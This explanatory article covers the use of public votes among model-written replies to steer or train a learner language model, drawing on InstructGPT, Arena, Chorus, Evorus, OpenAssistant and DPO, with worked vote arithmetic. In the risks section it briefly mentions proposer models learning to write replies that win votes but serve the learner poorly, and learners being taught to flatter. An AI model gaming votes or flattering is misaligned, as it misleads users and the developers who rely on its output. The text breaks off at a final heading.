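# Using public votes to choose the replies that shape an AI model

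## What it means to let the public choose an AI's replies

Public selection of replies is a way of shaping a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. Several AI models each write a possible reply to the model being shaped, members of the public vote, and that model then reads the winning reply. This combines two established practices: developers already train models on human judgements about which reply is better, and since 2023 websites have let anyone vote between the answers of competing models. Evorus, an earlier crowd-run chatbot, put replies to a vote during live conversations. No one appears to have published a trial of the combined process with current language models, so claims about the whole process rest partly on inference from its parts.

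### One round in order

In an invented example, a developer is using a conversation to shape the behaviour of a new assistant, called the learner. A user has asked the learner for its opinion of her short story, and it rates the ending as weak. The learner opens the round by asking whether to tell her so.

Four other models, the proposers, each write one candidate reply without access to the others' replies. The frank reply is that the learner should name the weak ending, explain the problem and mention what works. The warm reply is that it should offer praise, since the user has shared something personal. The questioning reply is that it should first ask her what sort of response she hopes for, and the cautious reply is that it should not judge fiction at all.

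Members of the public then see the learner's message and the four candidate replies in shuffled order, without the proposers' names, and each votes for one. Of 1,000 voters, 380 choose the frank reply, 290 the warm one, 210 the questioning one and 120 the cautious one. The frank reply wins, though 620 people chose other replies, and a different voting rule might have produced a different winner.

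The winning reply becomes the answer to the learner's message. The learner reads it and writes its next message, which begins a new round. Early votes therefore carry extra weight, because they also affect what later rounds are about. If the warm reply had won, the learner's next message might well have been about how to praise, and the proposers would have had a different question to answer.

### Steering and training

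A developmental conversation is a continuing dialogue that shapes the learner, an AI model, through the text it reads, its weights, or both. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes in response to what it reads. Steering changes the learner's behavior through the text it reads, without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, and a training signal is any information a developer uses to change them.

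In the short-story case, steering means the frank advice is in the conversation and the learner bases its answer to the user on it. The effect disappears if the conversation is deleted. Training means the developer uses the vote to adjust the learner's weights. Months later, without the original exchange, the learner might then give a franker opinion of somebody's business plan. Or it might have learned only the tone of the winning reply, or a habit of finding fault with endings. The same vote can serve both purposes, and a developer has to decide which effect to aim for.

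Raising a machine through talk has precedents. In *It Takes a Village*, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2020) released the chatbot BabyBot into an established community on Twitch, a livestreaming site, for three weeks. The bot passed through Baby, Toddler, Adolescent and Teenager phases over ten streaming sessions. It generated sentences from a Markov chain, a table of which words tend to follow which, built only from the community's own chat messages. Members did not vote on what the bot learned, and whatever they typed became material, so the safeguard was largely the choice of community. Seering and colleagues contrasted this with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for what it picked up from users, and remarked that few parents would want the "Twittersphere" to raise their children. A public vote adds a filter that BabyBot lacked, but it still matters which public votes.

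*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the training half of the process. The learner was a very small language model, with 125 million weights, trained on 100 million words. It continued a dialogue, a much larger teacher model rewrote the continuation to be more coherent and less repetitive, and the researchers trained the learner to favour the rewrite over its own attempt. The learner's replies became more grammatical and cohesive. Adapting the teacher's language to the learner's level added little, and models first trained on fewer than 100 million words often became unstable when given the same training. The experiment shows that dialogue with another model can supply a usable training signal. However, it used a single teacher with fixed instructions, and it measured fluency, which is very different from the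 judgement needed in the short-story case.

### How models learn from preferences

The standard method for training on human judgements goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from the internet and often did not do what users asked. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

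The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a reply and returns a number, higher for replies that the contractors would probably like. Finally, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 more prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted InstructGPT's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

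Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The method lowered the model's performance on standard language tests, but the researchers could recover most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

The reward model can score any number of replies that no person has read, which extends human judgement but also carries a risk. Optimisation favours whatever scores well, including replies that score well by mistake. The reward model also determines whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the language model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. In a preliminary check,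 labellers who had produced no training data liked the results about as much as those who had, which is mildly reassuring, though the same company had recruited both groups.

Public votes could replace contractors as the source of preference pairs. A voter who picks the frank reply from the four candidates ranks it above each of the other three, which yields three pairs but doesn't show how the other three compare with one another. In the short-story case, voters compare things that others might say to the model, whereas InstructGPT's labellers compared things the model itself might say. The developer must therefore decide how a preference about advice should change the model that receives it.

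### From votes to scores

Pairwise choices become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option one number, its score s, and makes the chance that option A beats option B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here e is the constant 2.718... When the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. Rearranged, it says that the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

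s_A − s_B = ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ]

Suppose 100 people see only the frank and the warm reply, and 60 choose the frank one. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the frank reply's score is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41. A split of 90 to 10 would give a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions.

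The model is useful because it combines the results of different comparisons. If the warm reply in turn beats the cautious one by 60 to 40, the frank reply scores about 0.81 above the cautious one, and the formula predicts that it would beat it with 69% of the vote. Real voters may split differently, and then no set of scores fits every pair exactly. A computer therefore finds the scores that minimize the total penalty across all votes. The penalty for each vote is −ln p, where p is the probability that the scores gave to the voter's choice. With only the frank and warm replies, the total is lowest when the predicted chance that a voter picks the frank reply equals its observed share of the vote, 0.6. Reward models commonly learn by minimizing the same penalty, but their scores come from a network that takes the text as input, so they can also rate replies that were not in the vote.

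A gap of 0.41 can arise in at least two ways. Every voter might choose frankness six times in ten, or 60 people might always want frankness while 40 always find it unkind. The formula gives the same score in both cases, so a model trained on that score can't learn from it that a large minority objects. When voters compare all pairs equally often, the scores also rank the replies in the same order as a Borda count, a method from voting theory.

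### Arena, and what changes when the vote picks the next reply

The largest source of public votes on AI replies is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later operated as LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked users to compare answers instead of grading them because a shared grading scheme would be hard to enforce across so many different users, while almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each AI model a score, instead of scoring each reply, and rank the models on a public leaderboard.

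Arena's *FAQ* says that votes count towards the rankings only if people cast them before learning the models' names. Arena had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 82 million by June 2026, when it reported over 10 million monthly users.

These votes already indirectly influence how developers build models. Arena tells visitors on its *How It Works* page that it shares some of their feedback with model developers. Companies can enter unreleased models under codenames, and Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that it gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve. In 2025 LMArena said it passed 20% of its data back to providers. Evaluation has also become a business. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualised revenue of 100 million dollars eight months after Arena launched a paid service.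 The French government runs a comparable site, where users can react to single messages as well as vote on a whole conversation (*compar:IA*, 2026).

A model needs at least 1,000 Arena votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and the developer decides what to do with the ranking. In the process discussed here, the vote itself decides what happens next to a particular learner. The short-story round used 1,000 votes on one message, and at that rate all of Arena's 82 million votes would cover 82,000 rounds. Arena users also wrote the prompts themselves and know what a good answer would have done for them, whereas the short-story voters judge advice to somebody else.

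Even the "both are bad" button means something different in a developmental conversation than on Arena, where it just adds data. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which analyses public Arena records, counts a tie as half a win for each side and keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome. A developmental conversation needs something to show the learner, so its designer must decide in advance what happens when voters reject every candidate.

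### Why ask the public, and what might go wrong

The usual argument for public selection is that an open vote can draw on far more people, and more kinds of people, than the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT. Another argument is legitimacy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds a path to "a more democratic and participatory kind of AI alignment" in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, though the public there helped write a model's principles and did not pick its replies. Votes can also be cheap, since Arena's users supply them while using leading models for free.

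However, people decide for themselves whether to vote, so the voters may differ from the public they represent. A majority can win round after round, so that the learner gets nothing from the minority. Voters may respond more to length and layout than to substance, a possibility that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines in votes from the French site. They may also favour flattery and so teach the learner to flatter, although participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one. Proposers that learn from their wins may start writing replies that win votes but serve the learner poorly. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studied a related danger by having models compete for a simulated audience. Interested parties may also manipulate the contest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a small group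 of companies test many variants in private and release only the best.

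## Systems in which crowds already chose a machine's replies

Ten years before Arena opened, people were already voting on the replies of Chorus, a chat assistant with no language model. Several people, hired through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, read each message, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals, while users appeared to be talking to a single partner. In *Chorus* (Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues, 2013), the system sent a reply once a majority of the connected workers had voted for it. Workers could change their votes. If a worker disconnected, the system cancelled that worker's votes, so nobody could back a weak reply and then leave to lower the number needed for a majority.

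Workers earned one cent for every 1,000 points. They received 20 points for any action, 1,000 for voting for a winning reply and 3,000 for writing one. Each further contribution earned less until the user wrote again, which discouraged workers from submitting too many replies. The scheme also rewarded workers for guessing what others would choose, because a worker who expected the best reply to lose would earn more by voting for the likely winner. A public process that gives voters points for backing winners would create the same incentive.

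Twelve users tested Chorus on scripted tasks, such as finding things to do in Houston that were not too touristy, and 100 workers took part. The researchers compared the full system with a version that sent every proposal without a vote and another run by a single worker. Of the 960 messages they classified, 88.3% were on topic, compared with 95.6% of those that passed the vote. Voting added little delay, as the first reply took 50.1 seconds on average with a vote and 44.6 without. The single-worker version took 103.4 seconds and failed four of its twelve tests, while both crowd versions completed every task. Most of the gain in speed and reliability therefore came from having several people at work, and the vote modestly improved relevance. If the proposers are capable language models, nearly every candidate reply will be on topic, and voters will have to choose between acceptable replies,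 a task the researchers did not measure.

Workers also came and went during a conversation, and newcomers had no time to read everything the user had ever said. Chorus gave them a short list of important facts, which workers compiled and ranked by vote. In an early version the same people handled both the chat and the list, but this was too much work, so the researchers hired a separate group for the list. A developmental conversation will have the same problem, because someone who joins at the fortieth round will judge replies to a message that depends on thirty-nine earlier ones. Few members of the public will read them all, so whoever summarizes them for voters will have some influence over the vote.

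### Evorus: chatbots join the ballot

Evorus kept the paid workers and added chatbots as proposers. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, wanted an assistant that people could use from the first day, and that would need less human work as its automated parts improved. Up to five workers took part in each conversation. An upvote counted 1 and a downvote minus 0.5, and the system sent a worker's reply to the user when

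upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers

With five active workers, the threshold was 2, which could be met by two upvotes, or by three upvotes against two downvotes. Workers automatically upvoted their own proposals, and when only one or two workers were active, that vote was enough. At least three workers were active for 77.56% of the workers' messages, so the remaining 22.44% needed no vote from anyone but their author.

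A worker could approve several replies. The first to reach the threshold won, and the others expired without being formally rejected and disappeared from the workers' screens. Speed therefore counted as well as quality, and Huang and colleagues noted that some expired replies were good but came too late for the conversation. The rule can also leave a round without a winner. In the short-story vote, the threshold for 1,000 voters would have been 400, and the frank reply had 380. Nothing would have gone to the learner unless people could approve more than one reply, as in Evorus.

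The votes also taught Evorus which chatbot to call. For each new message it ranked the bots by

P(bot | message) ≈ P(bot) × similarity

Here P(bot) is a running estimate of how often people accept the bot's replies:

P(bot) = (accepted replies + 24.9) / (user messages since the bot joined + 83)

The two constants give a new bot a starting estimate of 0.3, as though it already had a record of 83 messages. If people accept five of its replies over the next 50 messages, the estimate falls to 29.9/133, or about 0.22. The system may therefore still call a bot that does poorly at first.

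The similarity term measured how closely the new message resembled those the bot had handled well. Evorus represented each message as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of related meaning close together. The similarity was d₂ / (d₁ + d₂), where d₁ was the distance from the new message to the average of the messages the bot had answered successfully, and d₂ was the distance from the new message to the average of all user messages. This value approaches 1 as the new message gets closer to the average of the bot's past successes. Evorus called the top-ranked bot and a random lower-ranked one, so that lower-ranked bots also had a chance to improve their records.

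This kind of learning changed whose replies appeared on the ballot without changing how any chatbot wrote. However, one of the bots, Chorus Bot, used earlier votes in later conversations. It searched 3,814 old user messages for the ones most like the new message, then offered a reply that workers had accepted at the time. In a public process, a developer could use Evorus's ranking to decide which proposers to invite to a round, without training the learner.

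### What happened when people used it

Evorus ran from March to September 2017 on Google Hangouts, a messaging service. Eighty volunteers held 281 conversations with it, 129 of them in a middle phase when the researchers turned off all the automation for comparison. In the opening phase, with 34 users and 113 conversations, the system called one of four chatbots at random every half minute. Automated replies were chosen 12.44% of the time. Accepted messages needed 13.81% fewer human upvotes than in the middle phase and cost an average of 14.2 cents each, compared with 21.1 cents. The two phases had different users and took place in different months, so some of the saving may have had other causes.

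Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not made the conversations worse. Eight crowd workers rated samples on a five-point scale, and satisfaction averaged 3.57 with automated replies and 3.47 without. But clarity (3.74 against 4.04) and responsiveness (3.52 against 3.88) were lower with automation, so the evidence for equal quality is weaker than the satisfaction score suggests. Some bad replies also got through. One bot told a user who had asked about the new iPhone that there was no iPhone 7, and a worker later remarked in the chat that some automatic replies made no sense. Nothing like the corruption of Tay happened, which Huang and colleagues credited partly to the paid workers who checked the replies.

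The researchers turned on chatbot ranking only in the last phase, which began in September and covered 39 conversations. They also added a weather bot and a restaurant bot, with three example messages for each. Whenever Evorus ranked the weather bot first, the user was talking about the weather, but it did so for only 47% of weather messages. When it ranked the restaurant bot first, the user was talking about restaurants 67% of the time, and it did so for only 20% of restaurant messages. A few examples were enough for Evorus to choose these bots fairly accurately, but it would have needed many more accepted replies to recognise the messages it missed.

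### Stock phrases and missing disapproval

The most successful chatbot of the opening phase was Filler Bot, which picked at random from thirteen stock phrases, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" A chatbot's reply needed only one human vote at that stage, and workers accepted 41.67% of Filler Bot's replies. The acceptance rate was 33.33% for Interview Bot, which drew on transcripts of celebrity interviews, and 30.99% for both Chorus Bot and Cleverbot, a public chatbot with more than 200 million past conversations to use. For human workers' replies, it was 72.04%.

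In the last phase a chatbot's reply needed two votes, and Chorus Bot took the lead. The second vote may have weeded out empty replies, but the researchers had also begun to call two bots every ten seconds and to choose one of them by its record, which could also explain the result.

Filler Bot's success is easier to explain, because a phrase that fits almost any message is hard to object to, and a worker's approval means only that the reply is acceptable. In the short-story vote, the closest equivalent is the reply that asks the user what she hopes for, which would suit nearly any request for an opinion. Asking may be right in that case, but a proposer that recommended it in every round might win many votes and teach the learner very little.

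Huang and colleagues also tried to automate the voting. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 1,682 replies that workers had approved and 674 that they had disapproved of during an earlier public run of Chorus. On examples held back from training, it recognised 98.2% of the approved replies but only 13.4% of the disapproved ones. When it approved a reply, it was right 74% of the time. Approved replies made up 71% of the examples, so a program that approved everything would have recognised all of them and been right 71% of the time. The classifier's three most useful clues concerned the past record of the worker who had written the reply, so it had partly learned which workers' replies people accept.

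The researchers therefore let the classifier upvote replies but never downvote them, and only when its confidence was fairly high. In the opening phase, each of its votes also needed a human upvote alongside it. They suspected that it had been trained on too few examples of disapproval, because Chorus had encouraged upvotes more than downvotes. A public process in which each voter picks one winner would collect no explicit disapproval at all. If the cautious reply came last with 120 votes, no one could tell from the records whether the other 880 people thought it harmful or merely second best.

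### Robots that lived or died by votes

Evorus relied on paid workers, a few at a time. Twitch Plays Robotics, a project from a group at the University of Vermont, opened the voting to anyone watching. Viewers of a Twitch stream typed commands to simulated robots and judged whether the robots obeyed. The robots responded with movements instead of sentences, but the arrangement is otherwise close to the one considered here, since members of the public gave feedback on a machine's responses in the hope of improving it.

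*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* describes a stream of robots that began on 29 October 2015. Every three minutes, the command that viewers had typed most often took effect, and six sets of random movements followed, each lasting 30 seconds. Viewers judged the movements by typing a letter for yes or no. Over 22 days, 424 people took part, and only 28% of their 7,503 verdicts were positive. The robots learned nothing during the stream. Afterwards, Anetsberger and Bongard trained small neural networks to predict the verdicts for the most popular command, "jump", from the robots' touch sensors. The networks predicted better than chance on robots not used in training. Robots that spent less time touching the ground tended to get more approval, but the researchers could not tell whether the networks had learned that rule or a subtler one. The networks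 served as a simple reward model, and their success means that unpaid strangers had judged consistently enough for a machine to learn from them.

From 18 July to 18 August 2017, the votes also decided which robots survived. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, kept a population of 50 robots with ten types of body. The system repeatedly drew two at random and compared their obedience (yes votes minus no votes) and popularity (likes minus dislikes). If one robot was ahead on both, and viewers had not seen it more often, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other. In its *FAQs*, Twitch Plays Robotics invited viewers to like a disobedient robot if it was funny or showed promise, since likes helped protect it from deletion.

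The 550 users gave 17,229 likes and dislikes, but the robots did not learn to obey more commands. Mahoor and colleagues mainly blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old. Robots that had adapted to one command were likely to be eliminated when the crowd moved on to another. The encoding may also have contributed, because each command reached the robot as a single random number, so "run" was no closer to "jog" than to "stop". The viewers did not always agree on what they were rewarding. One replied "thats how i run" when another objected that a robot was walking and not running.

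The longest deployment lasted from May 2019 to March 2020. Matthews and Bongard, in *Crowd grounding*, replaced the random numbers with word vectors, so that similar commands gave the robots similar inputs. They also showed two robots at once and asked which was better at the command. The stream showed more than two million evaluations, and about 1.2% of them received a vote. Of the 827 people who voted, half gave six votes or fewer, and one gave 3,963. Selection seemed to have only a small effect. Robots from older lines won slightly more approval, but the correlation between a robot's age and its average verdict was only 0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 60% of the newest robots received only disapproval, compared with about 40% of those whose line had lasted at least three generations.

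Matthews and Bongard suggested that the crowd had set the robots too many tasks, 641 commands in all. Having too few votes on each robot may have done as much harm. About half of the robots that received any verdict had only one or two before the system replaced them, so a single careless viewer could end a promising line. The group could have shown fewer robots and collected more votes on each. Developers who run a public vote must likewise choose between many rounds with few voters and few rounds with many. Changing tasks could also cause problems in a developmental conversation, where the topic changes every round. If the developer adjusts the learner's weights after each vote, training on a question about tact may undo what an earlier question about honesty had taught.

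DarwinTunes, a project by MacCallum and colleagues (2012), had already used public ratings to breed music over many generations. Its listeners at least judged the same sort of thing from one generation to the next.

### OpenAssistant: keeping the losing branches

OpenAssistant collected training data for language models from volunteers. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) aimed to give independent researchers the kind of data that companies kept private. On the project's website, volunteers could write an opening message, reply as the assistant, continue as the user, label messages for quality or spam, or rank several replies to the same message. The project combined their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities.

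Each conversation was a tree, in which a message could have several replies and each reply could have replies of its own. In the short-story case, the frank, warm, questioning and cautious replies could all have stayed in the record with their continuations, for a researcher to compare later. A live vote keeps one branch and drops the rest, so nobody finds out what the learner would have written after the warm reply. A developer could recover some of this information by continuing a few losing branches in private.

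More than 13,500 OpenAssistant volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Writing opening messages was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 never grew beyond the opening message, and only 10,968 were complete. When models write the candidate replies, volunteers can spend their time judging them, but OpenAssistant shows that people do the tasks they enjoy.

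The project rewarded volunteers with points and leaderboard rankings instead of money. Much of the reward for a reply came later, if others ranked it highly, and the volunteer could lose points if others marked it as spam. Moderators had a list, which they called the Trollboard, of the users who attracted the most complaints. When they deleted a message, they also had to delete every message beneath it, even harmless ones. This loss was tolerable in a tree with many branches, but a developmental conversation usually has only one, so removing a bad reply from the tenth round would mean discarding every round since.

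Köpf and colleagues used the data to train several open language models. Training on only the top-ranked conversations raised the score of Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights, from 72.3 to 74.0 on a set of standard language tests. The score of Pythia, which has 12 billion weights, stayed at 60.3. These results show that volunteers' conversations can be useful training material, but not how much the ranking helped, because no Falcon model in the comparison was trained on the same conversations without the ranking.

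OpenAssistant also used the rankings to train reward models, as InstructGPT had. Optimising a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights against the reward model raised its chat-quality rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. InstructGPT had improved more, and more evenly. Köpf and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of who wrote the ranked replies. OpenAI's contractors had ranked text written by the model in training, while OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked text written by people, so OpenAssistant's reward model had to grade a kind of writing it had not been trained on. A reward model trained on public votes about the proposers' replies would have the same problem grading the learner's replies.

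The volunteers were also not representative of the public. A small group of very active users supplied a large share of the data. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project recruited respondents through its own chat server, so these figures may best describe its most committed members. PRISM, a later collection of people's ratings of model replies, recorded each rater's background.

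### Recent projects that come close

No published trial of the full process has come to light, but two projects have some of its parts.

Visitors to the French site described in *compar:IA* can converse with two models over many turns. They write more than 94% of the prompts themselves instead of using the site's suggestions. As on Arena, they judge answers to their own questions, and their votes do not determine which reply the conversation continues from.

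A small web project called Benevolent Dictator comes closer to a public ballot. Someone submits a question about government or civic policy, an AI system answers immediately, then a human participant answers, and the public votes for the answer it prefers. According to Benevolent Dictator's *About This Project*, the votes go into a running record of collective preference, and nobody trains a model on them.

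## Deciding how a winning reply changes the learner

When a vote closes, the developer has a winning reply, several losing replies and a count of the votes. The developer can use these to choose who advises the learner next, what text the learner reads or how its weights change. These methods differ in how much of the voting information they use and in how easily the developer can undo a mistake.

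### Leaving the weights alone

The lightest use of a vote is to decide which proposer to call next, as Evorus did when it ranked its chatbots by their records. If votes do nothing else, the developer or a random draw picks the reply that the learner reads, and the public influences only who writes later replies. The only lasting record of the votes is each proposer's success rate, which the developer can reset at any time, although text from the favoured proposers stays in the conversation. This use suits an early trial, when nobody knows yet whether the voters choose well, or a process with many proposers and room for only four on the ballot.

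A vote has a more direct effect when the winning reply enters the learner's context, the text it reads before it writes. The learner doesn't see the losing votes, so it can't tell a narrow win from a landslide. In the short-story case, the developer could add the tally or the runner-up to the message, and a capable learner might then be frank but take more care over its tone. Deleting a winning reply ends its direct effect, but the learner's later messages still build on it. This method suits a single assistant in one long conversation, or a developer who wants to see how the votes affect the learner before training on them.

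### Fine-tuning on the selected conversation

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen texts. The developer adjusts the learner's weights so that it is more likely to generate the conversation that resulted from the votes.

The effect on the learner depends on which messages it is trained to predict. Training it to predict the winning replies teaches it to sound like its advisers. Training it to predict only its own messages, with the advice still in its context, may make it better at following advice but no franker without it. The developer can avoid this second problem by removing the advice from the training text, so that the learner learns to answer frankly from the user's request alone.

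Fine-tuning trains the learner on each winning reply in turn but ignores the vote margins, so a reply that won by 380 votes to 290 counts as much as one that won by 900 to 50. It is therefore better suited to rounds in which most voters agreed. There is no simple way to remove the influence of one bad round. The developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything the learner has picked up since. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay fixed, is easier to detach.

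*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a competition between whole models instead of replies. Contributors are divided into groups, each group fine-tunes its own copy of a model, and the best copy becomes the starting point for the next round. No human voters took part in the tests. In one test, the researchers trained a model to write Reddit comments with a given emotion, using a pool of 100 existing comments close to that emotion. In each of three rounds, they divided the remaining comments among three copies of the model. They kept the copy whose output an emotion classifier rated closest to the target, and removed the comments used to train it from the pool.

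The researchers compared the final winner with a single model trained on all 100 comments at once. The winner's average distance from the target was 55% smaller for neutral comments, 20% smaller for disappointment and 5% smaller for nervousness. However, selection may not explain all of the improvement, because the winner had been through three rounds of training instead of one, and the classifier that measured success had also picked the winners.

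The other test was a simulation without a language model. Fifty users, represented by their film preferences in a dataset called MovieLens, worked in three groups for 100 rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation 50 times. A point in a space of film genres represented the model, and each group moved its copy towards the average of its members' tastes. The target was the taste of one randomly chosen user, who stood in for an expert. To imitate human error, the simulation kept a wrong copy 5% of the time. Users earned points when their group did well, and more points gave them more influence in later rounds. As the number of users grew from 10 to 100, the points reflected each user's actual contribution less accurately.

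Sotiropoulos and colleagues assumed that everyone took part honestly. In both tests, they also chose the winning copy using a fixed target, which a public vote lacks. *Crowd-SFT* is therefore evidence that competing training runs can help a model reach a known goal. Voters might struggle to tell which of three slightly different learners is best.

### Training on winners and losers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from the losing replies as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that InstructGPT needed. For a message x with a winning reply w and a losing reply l, training tries to minimise this loss:

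loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β ln[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the learner, with its current weights, would write w in answer to x. π_ref(w|x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the learner from before this training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely the learner is than the reference model to write a reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two terms into a predicted chance that a voter prefers w. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β ln(π/π_ref) as the reply's score. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the learner close to the reference model.

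Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted chance is one half and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. With β = 1, the predicted chance rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the chance rises only to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63, so the learner must change the probabilities much more to fit the same vote.

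Each training step pushes the winning reply's probability up and the losing reply's down, pushing hardest on pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or improved on the older method in summarising and single-turn dialogue.

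If the developer puts the proposers' advice directly into the formula, the learner gets better at writing advice. To change how the learner treats users, the developer could have it answer the user twice, once after reading the frank advice and once after reading the warm advice. The developer would then enter the two answers in the formula as the winner and the loser, leaving out the advice. Nobody voted on those answers, so this assumes that people who prefer the frank advice would also prefer the answer it leads to.

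This method has the advantage that the learner trains on its own writing. When Rafailov and colleagues could not start from the model that had produced the replies, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the winning replies to bring it closer to that model. A developer who trained directly on the proposers' words would need a similar step.

The developer can preserve the balance between the frank and warm replies, 380 to 290, by recording one pair for each voter's choice, but loses it by recording only the winner in a single pair. Mistakes are as hard to undo as with fine-tuning. DPO suits votes in which the losing replies are examples of what to avoid. The short-story vote isn't clearly one of these, since 290 people thought the warm reply was the best of the four, and DPO would make that reply less likely.

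### Training a reward model

A reward model is a network trained on the votes to score replies, and its scores then train the learner. The gaps between scores reflect the vote margins, but the network smooths them across similar messages, so one unusual round may have little effect. The developer can check the scores for obvious errors before the learner trains on them. If some votes turn out to be fraudulent, the developer can remove them, retrain the reward model and restart training from an older copy of the learner.

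Training a reward model is the most far-reaching use of a vote, because a few thousand choices can affect millions of training answers. Errors spread just as far, and according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a reliable reward model is hard to train. The method suits a large and varied collection of votes, since one conversation of forty rounds would give the reward model far too little to learn from.

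### How 60 to 40 becomes 58 to 1

Training with a reward model usually aims for high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the learner's probabilities have moved. Rafailov and colleagues used a known solution to this problem, in which the best possible learner writes reply y with a probability proportional to

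π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward, or score. DPO aims at the same solution by a shorter route.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer the frank reply to the warm one, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The frank reply then scores ln 1.5 higher, so the trained learner's odds of writing it rather than the warm one are exp(ln 1.5 / β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of frank to warm | Share of warm replies |
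|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |

With β = 1, the learner's replies split as the voters did. With β = 0.1, the reply that 40 people preferred almost disappears. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) set β even lower, to 0.04, in most of the DPO experiments in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, which would give odds of about 25,000 to 1 in favor of the winning reply. Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution that these figures describe.

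The starting odds matter too. If the reference model is nine times as likely to write the warm reply, training with β = 0.1 still gives the frank reply odds of about 6 to 1. With β = 1, the warm reply keeps odds of 6 to 1 even though most voters rejected it. A high β therefore keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which helps a minority of voters only when the reference model already tends to write the reply they prefer.

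Developers sometimes want amplification. Rafailov and colleagues gave the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should be able to recognize but should not repeat in half of its answers. Similarly, if 60% of voters pick the correct sum, the learner should give the correct sum every time. When the choice is whether to be frank or warm about a story, both answers can be reasonable. Even then, an exact 60 to 40 split would be a poor goal, because users would get frankness or warmth by chance. It would be better for the learner to predict which users want which, but it can't learn that from a bare count of votes.

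Some ways of recording the vote amplify the majority even more. If the developer records only that the frank reply won, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of that reply rise, so training keeps pushing the odds up until it ends. Soft labels prevent this by recording the vote shares. The loss becomes 0.6 times the loss for a frank win plus 0.4 times the loss for a warm win, and it is lowest when the predicted chance of a frank vote is 0.6. But this corrects only the prediction about voters. The learner's own odds are still 1.5 to the power 1/β, or 58 to 1 when β is 0.1. To bring the learner's replies close to 60 to 40, the developer could fine-tune it on both replies in that proportion.

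Putting only the winning reply in the conversation is harsher on the minority because it leaves the losing advice out of the learner's context entirely. It is also gentler because the learner's weights don't change, so the learner can still write the warm reply in another conversation.

### Each winner changes the next ballot

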